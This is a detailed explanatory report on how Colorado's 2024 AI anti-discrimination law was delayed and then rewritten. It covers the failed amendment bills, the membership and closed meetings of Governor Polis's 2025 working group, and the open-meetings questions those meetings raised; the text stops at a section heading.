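# How Governor Polis's Colorado AI Policy Working Group was formed and reached consensus

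## The 2024 law and the failed attempts to amend it

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group was a small body of business, technology, consumer and civil rights representatives. Jared Polis, the state's Democratic governor, appointed it in October 2025 to rewrite a state law on artificial intelligence before the law took effect. The group met largely in private. On 17 March 2026 it released a draft bill (the framework), which its members unanimously supported. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, an act developed from the framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

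The law it replaced, SB 24-205, dates from May 2024. KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station, describes it as the country's first comprehensive law on how companies and governments use AI to make important decisions about people. It did not cover deepfakes or fraud. By the autumn of 2025, legislators had tried to amend it in both a regular and a special session, but had only postponed it.

### What the 2024 law required

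The law divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them. An employer that screens job applications with an outside vendor's software, for example, is a deployer. Most of the duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a consequential decision as one with a material effect on a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This bar was low enough that the law might have covered the software behind a credit score that a loan officer merely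 consulted.

The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of their race, age, disability, sex or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a company could violate the law without meaning to discriminate. The Colorado Sun (2024) contrasted this feature with older laws against intentional discrimination.

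Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that carried out the law's more specific duties was presumed to have used such care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

A developer had to give deployers documentation on a system's training data, limitations, testing and proper use, and to post a public summary of its high-risk systems. If the developer learned that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

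A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards. It had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification. It also had to notify people before using a high-risk system to make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, such as a refused loan, it had to give the person the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered discrimination had the same 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk programme and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

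Only the attorney general could enforce the law. Individuals had no private right of action, meaning they could not sue under it. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

### Reservations and a promise of changes

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, wrote the law. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Rodriguez and a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, drafted identical bills that other states or Congress could copy. Connecticut's governor then announced that he would veto Maroney's bill. Rodriguez went ahead alone, even though Polis's own administration and others called for a task force instead. Colorado's bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7.

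Polis signed the law on 17 May 2024 with a letter to legislators explaining his reservations. He warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that could slow innovation, and he urged industry and others to "fine tune" the provisions before the duties began on 1 February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. Richards (2024), an executive at the US Chamber of Commerce, thought the statement sounded more like a veto. Earlier that month, Polis had told reporters that the long lead time made him comfortable with the measure.

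Industry wanted changes too. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, said the lawmaking was "rushed" and the definition of AI was broad enough to describe all software. It also objected that people who could not tell whether a decision was discriminatory would appeal any decision they disliked. Consumer advocates had the opposite complaints. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the enforcement provisions were very weak and the small-business exemption was far too broad, though he thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

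On 13 June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They said they would narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and focus regulation on developers, sparing smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary third-party software. They would replace proactive disclosure with later investigation by the attorney general, and a consumer's "appeal" would mean a complaint to the attorney general. They were also open to delaying the law. Read literally, the letter meant that Rodriguez would remove much of what he had just passed, since notices and appeals to the deployer were central to the law. The letter was not binding, and consumer groups had not signed it.

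### The 2024 task force

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force was formally responsible for finding amendments. The legislature created it by rewriting the mandate of an existing panel on facial recognition. The governor and the leaders of both parties in each chamber appointed its 26 members, according to the summary in Plural Policy's *HB 24-1468* (2024). Rodriguez was chair, and Representative Brianna Titone, a Democratic co-sponsor of the 2024 law, was vice chair. The other two legislators were Senator Mark Baisley and Representative Ron Weinberg. The remaining members included Scherer, Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association, Kjersten Forseth of the labour federation Colorado AFL-CIO, and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports.

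The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force held six public meetings between August 2024 and January 2025. It heard from companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, from civil liberties and consumer groups, and from state agencies that would be affected by the law. Its *Report and Recommendations*, published in February 2025, sorted the issues by how close the two sides were to agreement and did not propose a bill.

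| How close the sides were | Issues |
|---|---|
| Apparent consensus | A "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report leaves unnamed |
| Agreement achievable with more time | A more specific definition of consequential decisions; the lists of exemptions; developers' documentation; the timing of impact assessments |
| Agreement dependent on trades across several sections | The definition of algorithmic discrimination; reports to the attorney general; the content of risk programmes |
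| Firm disagreement | The meaning of "substantial factor"; the duty of care; the small-business exemption; a right to cure, meaning time to fix a violation before enforcement; trade secrets; the consumer's appeal; the attorney general's rule-making power and possibly the law's start date |

The last row contains most of what made the law burdensome to companies and valuable to consumer groups. The task force said it could not make substantive recommendations on those issues. Byte Back, a newsletter that covered the final meeting, described the members as having formed two coalitions, industry and public interest, that were still deeply divided. Sorting the issues was useful nonetheless, because it recorded which concessions depended on one another and would have to be negotiated together later. For instance, the public interest side's position on the definition of discrimination might depend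 on what duties companies kept and who enforced them.

### The death of SB 25-318

Rodriguez introduced his own bill, SB 25-318, about a week before its committee hearing on 5 May 2025, and the session ended on 7 May. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025), the bill would have abolished the duty of reasonable care, ended deployers' duty to report discrimination to the attorney general and tied algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing discrimination law. It would have delayed many requirements until January 2027. It would also have raised the threshold for an exemption from certain disclosure duties from fewer than 50 employees to fewer than 500 for two years, then lowered it to fewer than 100 in 2029.

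These concessions did not win over the industry, though two of them were on issues where the task force had found firm disagreement. At the hearing, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while TechNet, a technology trade group, and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The bankers feared having to notify customers every time a fraud filter blocked a card payment. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who had sat on the task force, called the bill "a last-minute, poorly executed patch".

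Forseth gave a different explanation in KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025). She said industry had won 90% of what it asked for, and she blamed the failure on technology companies' inability to agree among themselves. The figure comes from a lobbyist, but the bill's contents lend her some support, as does the association's main request at the hearing, which was for more time.

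In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) also asked for more time, recommending a one-year delay and calling the bill inadequate. He argued that developers should be responsible for impact assessments because deployers were too varied and unprepared to do them, and because policing every deployer would overwhelm his department. A year earlier, his office had taken nearly the opposite position, testifying that the 2024 bill might contain too few guardrails.

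Rodriguez had been willing to move the law's start date from February to April 2026. When the association insisted on the end of that year, he asked the committee to shelve his bill, and it voted 5–2 to do so. Later that day, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats, including US Senator Michael Bennet, wrote to legislators asking for a delay until January 2027. On 6 May, House Democrats tried and failed to add a delay to an unrelated bill.

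### The special session of August 2025

Polis called a special session for 21 August, mainly to close a $750 million state budget shortfall, and put the AI law on the agenda, giving the legislature another chance to amend it. He had come to see the law as a cost to state and local governments as well as to business, as Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) notes.

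Democrats introduced rival bills. Rodriguez's, SB 25B-004, would have replaced the 2024 law's duty of care and deployers' impact assessments with disclosure requirements. Deployers would have had to tell people in advance that they were using an algorithmic system and, within 30 days of using it, list up to twenty personal characteristics that had most influenced the output. People could have seen and corrected their data, and developers would have shared liability with deployers. Unions and consumer groups supported the bill.

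Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter sponsored HB 25B-1008, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The bill would have applied the state's existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination acts to AI and required certain systems to disclose that they were not human. TechNet's director called it a big step in the right direction, according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025), and a House committee advanced it 8–5 on the first day. The sponsors soon reduced the bill to a delay of the 2024 law until October 2026, which schools and the technology industry supported.

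Two other bills never came close to passing. One would have limited the law to decisions about employment and public safety. The other, Baisley's, would have repealed the law, but a Senate committee rejected the bill on the opening afternoon.

By this point even Rodriguez, the 2024 law's author, was ready to give up its duty of care, so the argument had moved to liability and disclosure, but it was no calmer. To get his bill out of the Senate Appropriations Committee on Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez enlarged the panel's Democratic majority and replaced a Democrat who seemed likely to vote no. Even then, the bill passed only 4–3. He also agreed to delay the law until May 2026, slightly later than the April date he had been willing to accept in the spring.

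That night leading Democrats told colleagues that they had the framework of a deal. Colorado Newsline, in a report carried by the Alamosa Citizen, listed the framework's elements as simpler disclosures, a right to correct personal data and a new division of liability between developers and deployers. But Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun, "There's no deal yet." Parts affecting the largest technology companies remained unsettled, and those companies' representatives complained that the negotiators had excluded them.

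By Monday morning the deal was failing, mainly because of disagreement over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer, labour and education groups had reached a compromise and that the technology industry had rejected it overnight. Titone, his co-sponsor, accused the big companies of refusing to compromise or accept any responsibility. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the proposal "fell short". It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the large companies had left the negotiations or had never been properly included in them, but in either case they were not part of the Sunday agreement.

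Rodriguez cut everything from his bill except a new start date for the law, 30 June 2026. Titone removed her name from the bill in protest. "I'm not going to support kicking the can down the road," she told The Colorado Sun (2025). Carter and the business groups welcomed the extra time. The Senate passed the bill 29–3 on Monday 25 August, and the House followed 48–14 the next day. Nearly all the opposition came from Democrats who objected to the delay. Polis signed it on 28 August. The new date fell after the 2026 regular session, so legislators had one more session to amend the law before it took effect.

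Four disputes remained open:

- Who should be liable when an AI system leads to discrimination: the developer, the deployer or both?
- How should the state enforce the law, and should companies get a chance to fix a violation first?
- What must a deployer tell people about a decision, and when can they ask a human to review it?
- Which tools and organisations should the law cover, and which should it exempt?

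## How the working group was set up and who sat on it

In August 2025 the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, a statewide business association, proposed another working group, led by a mediator, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations*. Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, had sat on the 2024 task force and later said she had suggested a professional facilitator about a year before Polis agreed to one.

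The Chamber's account of the August talks helps explain the proposal. Dollar (2025) wrote in *Special Session Recap*, on the Chamber's website, that the Chamber was still sending offers to Rodriguez when the House sponsors of SB 25B-004, consumer groups and unions announced a broad agreement. The Chamber and technology companies then told legislators that no agreement existed, while Rodriguez accused the technology industry of backing out of one. With a mediator and a fixed list of members, everyone would know whose consent counted, which could at least prevent confusion about whether there was a deal.

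In the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation* (2025), Furman criticised the "rushed special session process" and said the proposed changes would have given Colorado a liability system unlike any other state's. A mediator could slow the talks and keep them orderly, but the members would still have to settle who would be liable for discrimination.

Polis adopted something close to the Chamber's design, though reporters differ on how directly he took it from the Chamber. The Denver Post called the two formats similar, while Woodruff (2026) wrote in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* that Polis convened the group on the Chamber's recommendation. Either way, one party to the dispute had suggested the forum for settling it. That does not mean the forum favoured business, because a neutral facilitator protects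 both sides and Polis made the more important choice of whom to invite.

### The letter of 13 October 2025

Polis convened the group in a letter dated 13 October. The Gazette's *Gov. Polis convenes new working group to address Colorado’s lingering AI law* quotes some of its instructions. Members were to favour policies that were based on evidence, reduced bias, avoided ambiguity, helped innovation and economic growth, and matched national standards and best practices. Polis wrote that "Colorado should not go it alone" and told members to study how other states' laws, including California's, protected consumers and promoted innovation.

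That line reflected Polis's view that Congress should regulate AI. Congress had not done so, and that autumn's federal government shutdown was delaying it further. The working group therefore had no federal law to copy, and the laws of other states were the closest thing to a national standard.

The instruction was easier on members who wanted fewer duties than on those who wanted more. Anyone who proposed a rule that no other state had would need to explain why Colorado should be first, and Furman had used this argument against the liability proposal in August. But Polis had also listed reducing bias among his aims, so civil rights groups could cite the letter too.

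Polis told members to expect enforcement to be a major issue and to consider it "in the context of the other obligations placed on developers and deployers". This was sensible because a company that has to write an impact assessment every year has many chances to make a paperwork error, and so a good case for being given time to correct it. That case is weaker if the law requires only a short notice. The 2024 task force had already found that several disputes depended on one another in this way. Furman told The Gazette that enforcement was still the central sticking point.

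In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had published a letter announcing the changes they wanted, such as shifting regulation from deployers to developers. In the passages of the October letter that The Gazette quoted, Polis instead set tests that any solution should meet and left the members to find one. Consumer groups had never accepted the June 2024 promises, so a fresh start probably made it easier for them to take part.

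The stated purpose had also changed. When the Colorado General Assembly (2024) created the 2024 task force, it told members to propose protections for "consumers and workers". The governor's office later gave the working group's goals as protecting consumers, allowing innovation to thrive and ensuring that Colorado was not "left on an island", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. This description added innovation and no longer mentioned workers, although employment decisions such as hiring were still among the consequential decisions in the framework. The new goals were closer to the concerns Polis had raised when he signed the 2024 law.

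The members planned an organisational meeting for Thursday 16 October, about three months before the legislature reconvened in mid-January. The 2024 task force had taken longer than that to produce a report, which did not include a bill. Furman called the working group's schedule "aggressive" and said she would support another delay of the 2024 law if the group failed.

Her fallback affected the bargaining. If legislators did nothing, the 2024 law would take effect as written on 30 June 2026, which gave business groups a strong reason to make concessions and consumer groups something to trade. A second delay would have weakened both sides' reasons to bargain, and legislators had granted the first only two months earlier.

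### No lawmakers, no lobbyists and a professional facilitator

The 2024 task force included four legislators and some lobbyists. Polis appointed a smaller group with no legislators or lobbyists, and the group was to hire a professional facilitator. Furman told The Gazette that these differences made her optimistic.

In a statement the day before the first meeting, Polis presented the absence of elected officials as a way to give the work to experts, saying he was turning to "those who know this issue best" for a framework. Titone, the co-sponsor of the 2024 law, gave a different reason in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*, writing that no legislators took part "by design because of open meeting laws".

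The two reasons are compatible, but Polis's account is that leaving politicians out gave the group more knowledge, while Titone's is that it gave the group privacy. Hers fits the evidence better, because the 2024 task force had included experts alongside legislators such as Rodriguez. Furman and Anaya Robinson of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado sat on both bodies, so the group did not need to exclude legislators to get expertise. However, Titone was not involved in the decision, and she was writing five months after Polis made it.

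The choice also removed Rodriguez from the negotiations. He had written the 2024 law, chaired the task force that reviewed it and sponsored both of the main attempts to rewrite it. Coltrain and Klamann wrote in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*, a Denver Post report, that he had kept "a tight grip" on those earlier proposals. The working group's members could discuss a replacement without the law's author presiding. It is unknown whether Polis intended this, but it was one of the largest practical differences between the task force and the working group.

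Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026) that he had given the governor's office his priorities, which were that people should have access to the decision and a chance to correct mistakes. But he did not help draft the framework, and neither did any of the other legislators, who would have to sponsor and pass it. Leaving them out made it easier for the group to agree, but it also made the framework's future harder to predict. When the group released it in March 2026, there was no settled plan for getting a bill through the legislature.

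Polis's published statement did not explain why lobbyists were excluded. The exclusion evidently applied to individuals and not to organisations that lobby. Furman, who had a seat, runs an association that, by Dollar's account, led the coalition that got SB 25B-004 reduced to a delay. The Colorado Technology Association, which had opposed SB 25-318 in the spring, also had a seat. The rule could bring in people with authority over their organisations' positions. An association's president can accept a compromise on the spot more easily than a hired lobbyist, who must first consult a client.

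Berrick Abramson of Confluence Strategies facilitated the working group. He testified as neutral at a May 2026 legislative hearing on the resulting bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The 2024 task force had no comparable leader, since its chair had written the law under discussion.

Polis chose the working group's members himself, whereas in 2024 he had shared the appointments with legislative leaders. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* calls the group "hand-picked", and Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, says that Polis assembled it behind closed doors.

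This raises a doubt about the later unanimity, since a governor who picks every member can pick people likely to agree. Some evidence suggests Polis did not. Robinson and Furman had served together on a task force that ended in deadlock. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist in the group, recalled in The Gazette's *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* that he and others were "pretty skeptical at the beginning because people were so divided". Polis may still have passed over the people least willing to compromise on either side.

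### Three blocs and two headcounts

The Denver Post divided the members into developers of AI, agencies and companies that use it, and labour and advocacy groups that generally wanted tighter oversight. The first two groups match what the 2024 law calls developers and deployers. Separating them made sense because their interests conflict on liability. If a school district buys software that turns out to discriminate, the district would want the vendor to pay, even if the vendor blamed the way the district used it.

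The 2024 task force had split into two coalitions, industry and public interest. The new group often split the same way, with business and technology groups on one side of an issue and civil rights and labour groups on the other, according to The Sum & Substance. The third bloc made other alliances possible.

News reports differ on the size of the group. The Denver Post reported 18 members, while The Gazette reported 19 voting members and two nonvoting members. Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* also gave 18 in May 2026, but it may have taken the number from The Denver Post, which it relied on for its description of the group's format.

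Titone supports part of The Gazette's version. In March 2026 she told The Colorado Sun that "the voting members did agree", which implies that some members did not vote. If The Denver Post left out the two non-voting members, the counts differ by only one. The nineteenth member may have belonged to none of the three blocs, or Polis may have changed the list in the days around the first meeting. Both explanations are guesses. The group most likely had 18 or 19 voting members. The press coverage does not name the two non-voting members or their employers.

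### The known members

Neither the press coverage nor the legislature's record of the May 2026 hearing includes a complete list of members. Reporters identified six people as members and one further organisation that had a place in the group. The table assigns them to blocs based on what their organisations do, since reporters did not say which bloc each belonged to.

| Member | Organisation | Likely bloc | Connection to the 2024 task force |
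|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Burrows | Range Ventures, a venture capital firm | Developers, as an investor | His firm gave a presentation |
| Representative not named | Colorado Technology Association | Developers | Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, was a member |
| Loren Furman | Colorado Chamber of Commerce | Users of AI | Member |
| Roger Gose | Colorado Association of School Executives | Users of AI | None recorded |
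| Adam Fox | Colorado Consumer Health Initiative | Labour and advocacy | None recorded |
| Marissa Molina | Community Economic Defense Project | Labour and advocacy | None recorded |
| Anaya Robinson | ACLU of Colorado | Labour and advocacy | Member |

Some of these assignments are approximate. The Chamber represents many industries, and its members may include companies that build AI. Burrows joined the group as an investor. His Denver firm works with dozens of companies, many of them in Colorado, and he said the 2024 law would have affected all of them.

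Gose gave the bloc of AI users a voice from outside business. He directs technology for a school district in Garfield County and also represented an association of education technology leaders. He argued that small and medium-sized districts lacked the money and staff to comply with the 2024 law. People who distrusted that complaint from a software company could take it more seriously from a school district, which has no product to sell or investors to reassure.

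The membership of two other participants is less certain. Sam Gilman of the Community Economic Defense Project worked with Burrows as a go-between for the business and consumer sides. His colleague Molina was a member, but it is unclear whether Gilman also had a seat. The Colorado Hospital Association said in The Gazette's *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) that it was "grateful to have been involved" in the process behind the 2026 bill. Since the governor's office listed hospitals among the interests in the group, the association probably had a seat.

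The witness panels at the May 2026 hearing also suggest that three other people, or their organisations, took part: Hillary Jorgensen of the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, Kevin Vick of the Colorado Education Association and Joe Theine of the hospital association. They were among the nine witnesses on the first two panels, along with four known members (Robinson, Molina, Furman and Gose), the facilitator and Morris Saunders. This is weak evidence, because Fox, a confirmed member, spoke on a later panel that included a witness who represented no organisation.

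Five of the 26 people on the 2024 task force returned, according to The Gazette. Furman was one, and comparing the names shows that Robinson was another. Morris Saunders would be a third if she held her association's seat herself. The other two remain unidentified.

About three-quarters of the members were therefore new, but Polis had kept several of the organisations whose disagreement had produced the deadlock. Of the seven organisations in the table, three had been represented on the 2024 task force and a fourth, Range Ventures, had presented to it.

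### The balance of the group

The table cannot show how Polis divided the seats, because it covers fewer than half of them and reporters tend to quote people who are willing to speak. If he split 18 seats equally among the three blocs, six labour and advocacy members would have faced twelve developers and users of AI. That looks lopsided on questions where business and technology groups agreed, such as how long a company should have to fix a violation. On liability, developers and users had opposing interests, so the advocates could look for allies among the users. Every voting member backed the framework in the final vote, but the balance of seats can matter earlier, when members decide which draft to start from and which objections deserve another meeting.

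Descriptions of the membership differ most on labour. The governor's office mentioned groups representing consumers, hospitals, school districts, other users of technology, and large and small technology companies, but not unions or civil rights organisations. Klamann's *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination* listed "progressive and labor organizations" among the participants, and The Sum & Substance also included labour. Labour very likely had at least one seat, but none of the confirmed members comes from a union. Vick's organisation, a teachers' union, is the most likely candidate.

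No single union could have spoken for all the unions. At the May 2026 hearing, Vick supported the bill, while a local of the Communications Workers of America and the Boulder Area Labor Council asked for amendments. Dennis Dougherty of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state labour federation, spoke for a coalition of labour and civic groups and called himself "cautiously optimistic". Kjersten Forseth had represented the federation on the 2024 task force. Dougherty commented on the working group's draft much as an outsider would, but the federation may still have had a seat on the new group.

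How the largest technology companies were represented is also uncertain, and it matters more because their objections had ended the August deal. The governor's office said the membership covered large technology companies, but none of the reports names one as a member. They may have had employees in the group or relied on the Colorado Technology Association. Even if an association commits itself to a compromise, its members can still lobby against it in the legislature.

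The framework covers lending, insurance and housing, but the known members include no bank, insurer or landlord. However, Coltrain and Klamann reported that members were still arguing shortly before the final vote about whether to exempt insurers and hospitals altogether.

The known members from advocacy groups come from Colorado organisations or the state branch of a national one. None is from Consumer Reports, which had a representative on the 2024 task force. At the May 2026 hearing, Consumer Reports, the Data & Society Research Institute, Towards Justice and the Women's Foundation of Colorado asked for changes to the bill. This does not rule out their having had seats on the working group, since Furman, a member, also asked for changes.

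Polis kept elected officials out of the meetings, including Attorney General Weiser, whose department would enforce any new law and would have to write detailed rules under the framework. Weiser's staff may have attended without him. If they did not, the members were assigning work to a department that had no part in deciding how much it would have to do.

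## Five months of closed meetings and the objections to them

The working group first met on 16 October 2025, and its members were still negotiating on the night of Monday 16 March 2026. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) reports that members later said they had met for six months, though these dates span five, and had looked at 11 drafts. The final draft is labelled "Version: KILO", which fits that count because Kilo is the radio alphabet's word for K, the eleventh letter.

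### From the first meeting to the last night

Little is known about the autumn meetings. The Sum & Substance reported that members studied national policy trends, much as Polis's letter had asked, and worked out their goals and the risks of particular wordings. After the legislature convened in mid-January 2026, the group met more often and concentrated on liability, appeals and several key definitions.

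There seems to be no public account of how Berrick Abramson, the facilitator, ran the meetings or whether he wrote any of the drafts, so it is unclear how much credit he deserves.

More is known about the two go-betweens, Adam Burrows on the business side and Sam Gilman on the consumer side. Each could find out what his own side might accept before anyone made a formal offer, though neither has described a specific exchange. Burrows told The Gazette that liability and enforcement took hundreds of hours of discussion and negotiation. Even 200 hours over five months would average about nine hours a week, a lot for committee members with other jobs. He may have been adding up several people's time, but the figure suggests that much of the bargaining took place in calls and small meetings outside the full sessions.

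In the last weeks, members repeatedly postponed the final vote while they dealt with late issues, including whether to exempt hospitals and insurers, according to Coltrain and Klamann. Furman said that talks on other parts of the draft ran so long into Monday night that she suggested another postponement. Polis announced the framework the next day, though Furman said revisions were still coming in.

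### Deadlines, Washington and Palantir

The 2024 law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but the group had to finish early enough for a sponsor to turn its draft into a bill and get it through both chambers before the legislature was due to adjourn on 13 May. When the group released the framework, 57 days of the session remained. Further delay would have made it more likely that the 2024 law would take effect unchanged or that legislators would have to postpone it again.

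The federal government was also trying to stop state AI laws while the members negotiated. In December 2025, two months into the talks, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "excessive state regulation" of AI. Early in 2026, a news report excerpted in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *In the News* said that the administration planned to sue states over their AI laws. On the last day of the talks, The Washington Post reported that the administration was working with House Republicans to block state AI rules through federal legislation.

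This campaign could have encouraged companies to stall if they expected Congress to override state laws, while consumer groups with the same expectation might have settled for a narrower law that was less likely to attract a federal challenge. But the campaign had not removed Colorado's power to legislate, and Woodruff notes that states as politically different as California, Texas and Utah carried on with their own rules.

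No member of the group seems to have said publicly that federal pressure changed their position. But in May Rodriguez, who was outside the talks, presented the resulting bill as a response to the Trump administration, which he said had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". Weiser had agreed in April to suspend enforcement of the 2024 law because of a lawsuit by the AI company xAI and the US Department of Justice, but that was too late to influence the group's draft.

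Pressure also came from within Colorado. In February 2026 Palantir, a data analysis company, decided to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, and critics of the 2024 law blamed it for the loss. The Gazette reported that a departing technology company, which it did not name but which was evidently Palantir, had cited the AI rules as a concern and compared "state-level oversight" to the European Union's AI Act. Citing the rules as a concern is a weaker claim than saying they were the reason for leaving, and the law had not yet taken effect.

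The move was still politically useful. On 18 February Baisley, the Republican senator who had tried to repeal the law, joked in the Senate that Colorado was replacing the industry with prostitution, which a pending bill would have decriminalised. Furman, who wanted companies to keep doing business in Colorado, now had a prominent example of one leaving. There is no evidence that the move won her any particular concession.

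### What outsiders could see

There is no sign that the group held a public session or published an agenda or minutes. Woodruff wrote that its meetings were "not fully public", which might suggest that some part of them was open, but he gave no example. During the talks, the public knew about Polis's letter, the date of the first meeting, the names of some members and whatever those members told reporters. The text became public only after the group had finished with it.

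Even Senate Majority Leader Rodriguez had not yet reviewed the draft on the day of its release, and he declined to comment on it through a spokeswoman. The next day, he said in Axios' *Colorado nears deal to amend AI law* (2026) that he saw areas to change but appreciated that the members were "not throwing the baby out with the bath water".

The 2024 task force had worked much more openly. The Colorado General Assembly posted the task force's meeting dates, room in the state Capitol, agendas and participants' submissions on a public page. Submissions for the 20 December 2024 meeting included comments from the property website Zillow, consolidated proposals from technology associations, and marked-up copies of the law from the Business Software Alliance and a coalition of public interest groups. Anyone could compare the marked-up copies to see which sentences each side wanted to delete.

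The working group's ten earlier drafts are not public, so nobody can use them to trace how the members reached agreement. The final text shows what they agreed to, and some members have since explained parts of it, but it does not show who conceded what or in which order. Reconstructing a trade between liability and enforcement, for example, therefore means relying on participants, who had an interest in presenting the result as fair.

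### Few named critics

Journalists and lawyers often mentioned the secrecy. Coltrain and Klamann called the group "cloistered" by design. The Sum & Substance and Woodruff wrote that it worked "behind closed doors", and the law firm Clark Hill wrote "out of the public eye". None of them argued that the meetings should have been open.

Direct criticism of the closed meetings is much harder to find. In its May report, Axios wrote that for critics the unlikely alliance behind the bill was "a warning sign about legislation crafted behind closed doors", but it did not name any of them. It also described objections that technology and consumer advocates raised at the bill's first hearing, on 5 May, but these were about the bill's contents. The advocates wanted easier enforcement for developers or more protection for users.

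Rodriguez's complaints were similar. He told the hearing that he was "not happy with the end-all product" and that enough money had gone into influencing AI policy to build a new wing on the Capitol. He was attacking technology companies' lobbying, which he had watched for two years, and did not say that the group should have met in public. Robinson, the ACLU's representative, called the process "clear as mud", but he meant the route from framework to law, which the members had not planned.

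One likely reason for the silence is that many natural critics of a private negotiation between a governor and business, including the ACLU of Colorado and several consumer groups, had seats in the working group. The legislature had also tried an open task force, which ended in deadlock.

A stronger objection than any on record is that people without a seat on the working group could not testify on the bill until 5 May, eight days before the legislature was due to adjourn, and had no record of the bargaining. They had been able to read the framework since 17 March. At the hearing Adam Fox, a member from a consumer health organization, warned legislators that changes the working group had not agreed to "may disrupt the balance and compromise that has been created". He may have been right, but a legislator who wanted to alter a clause could find out what the members had traded for it only by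 asking them.

### The case for a private room

Fox told the same hearing that there had been "tradeoffs and concessions" on all sides. Furman said the agreement proved what was possible "when you put the right people in the room". Fox was asking legislators to leave the agreement alone, and Furman was praising the choice of participants. Neither explicitly said that the meetings had to be closed.

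Still, privacy could have made it easier to offer concessions. A business association might be willing to accept human review of refused loans if companies get time to correct violations. If it made that offer in public, its members would hear it before they knew what they would get in return, and opponents could treat it as the starting point for their next demand. In a closed meeting, it could withdraw the offer if the other side gave nothing. The same applies to a civil rights group considering giving up a duty it has defended for two years.

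In the August 2025 talks, a reported deal collapsed overnight. The working group, by comparison, could go through draft after draft without having to defend each one in public. But it also had a facilitator, a fixed membership and five months, compared with less than a week in August, so privacy alone does not explain how it reached consensus.

### Whether the Open Meetings Law applied

Titone said legislators were left out because of open meeting laws. The group may still have been subject to Colorado's Open Meetings Law, which also covers many bodies without legislators. Voters adopted the original version by initiative in 1972, and its opening declaration is that the formation of public policy "may not be conducted in secret".

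The law applies at state level to any "state public body". The Colorado Revised Statutes (2024) give two ways for a group to become one:

- It is an advisory, policy-making, rule-making, decision-making or formally constituted body of a state agency, a state authority, a public university's governing board or the legislature.
- It is a public or private entity to which the state, or a state official, has delegated "a governmental decision-making function".

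Whenever two members of a covered body discuss public business, the meeting must be open, and a telephone call counts as a meeting. The body must give notice before it adopts a position or gathers a majority of its members, and it must keep minutes. It cannot adopt a policy by secret ballot. It can go into closed session on a two-thirds vote, but only for certain subjects, such as property deals and legal advice.

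The two-member rule would have affected the working group more than having reporters in the room. The Colorado Department of Education's *State Task Forces and the Colorado Open Meetings Law* tells members of the task forces it supports to "refrain from privately deliberating about task force matters". Under that rule, Burrows could not have called another member to try out a compromise on liability. The law would have prohibited much of the go-betweens' work.

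Under the same guidance, the 2024 task force had to meet in public because a task force that the legislature creates is a state public body. Polis created the working group with a letter. The group was plainly advisory, but the law covers an advisory body only if it belongs to a listed institution, and the list does not include the governor.

#### The district attorney's advisory board

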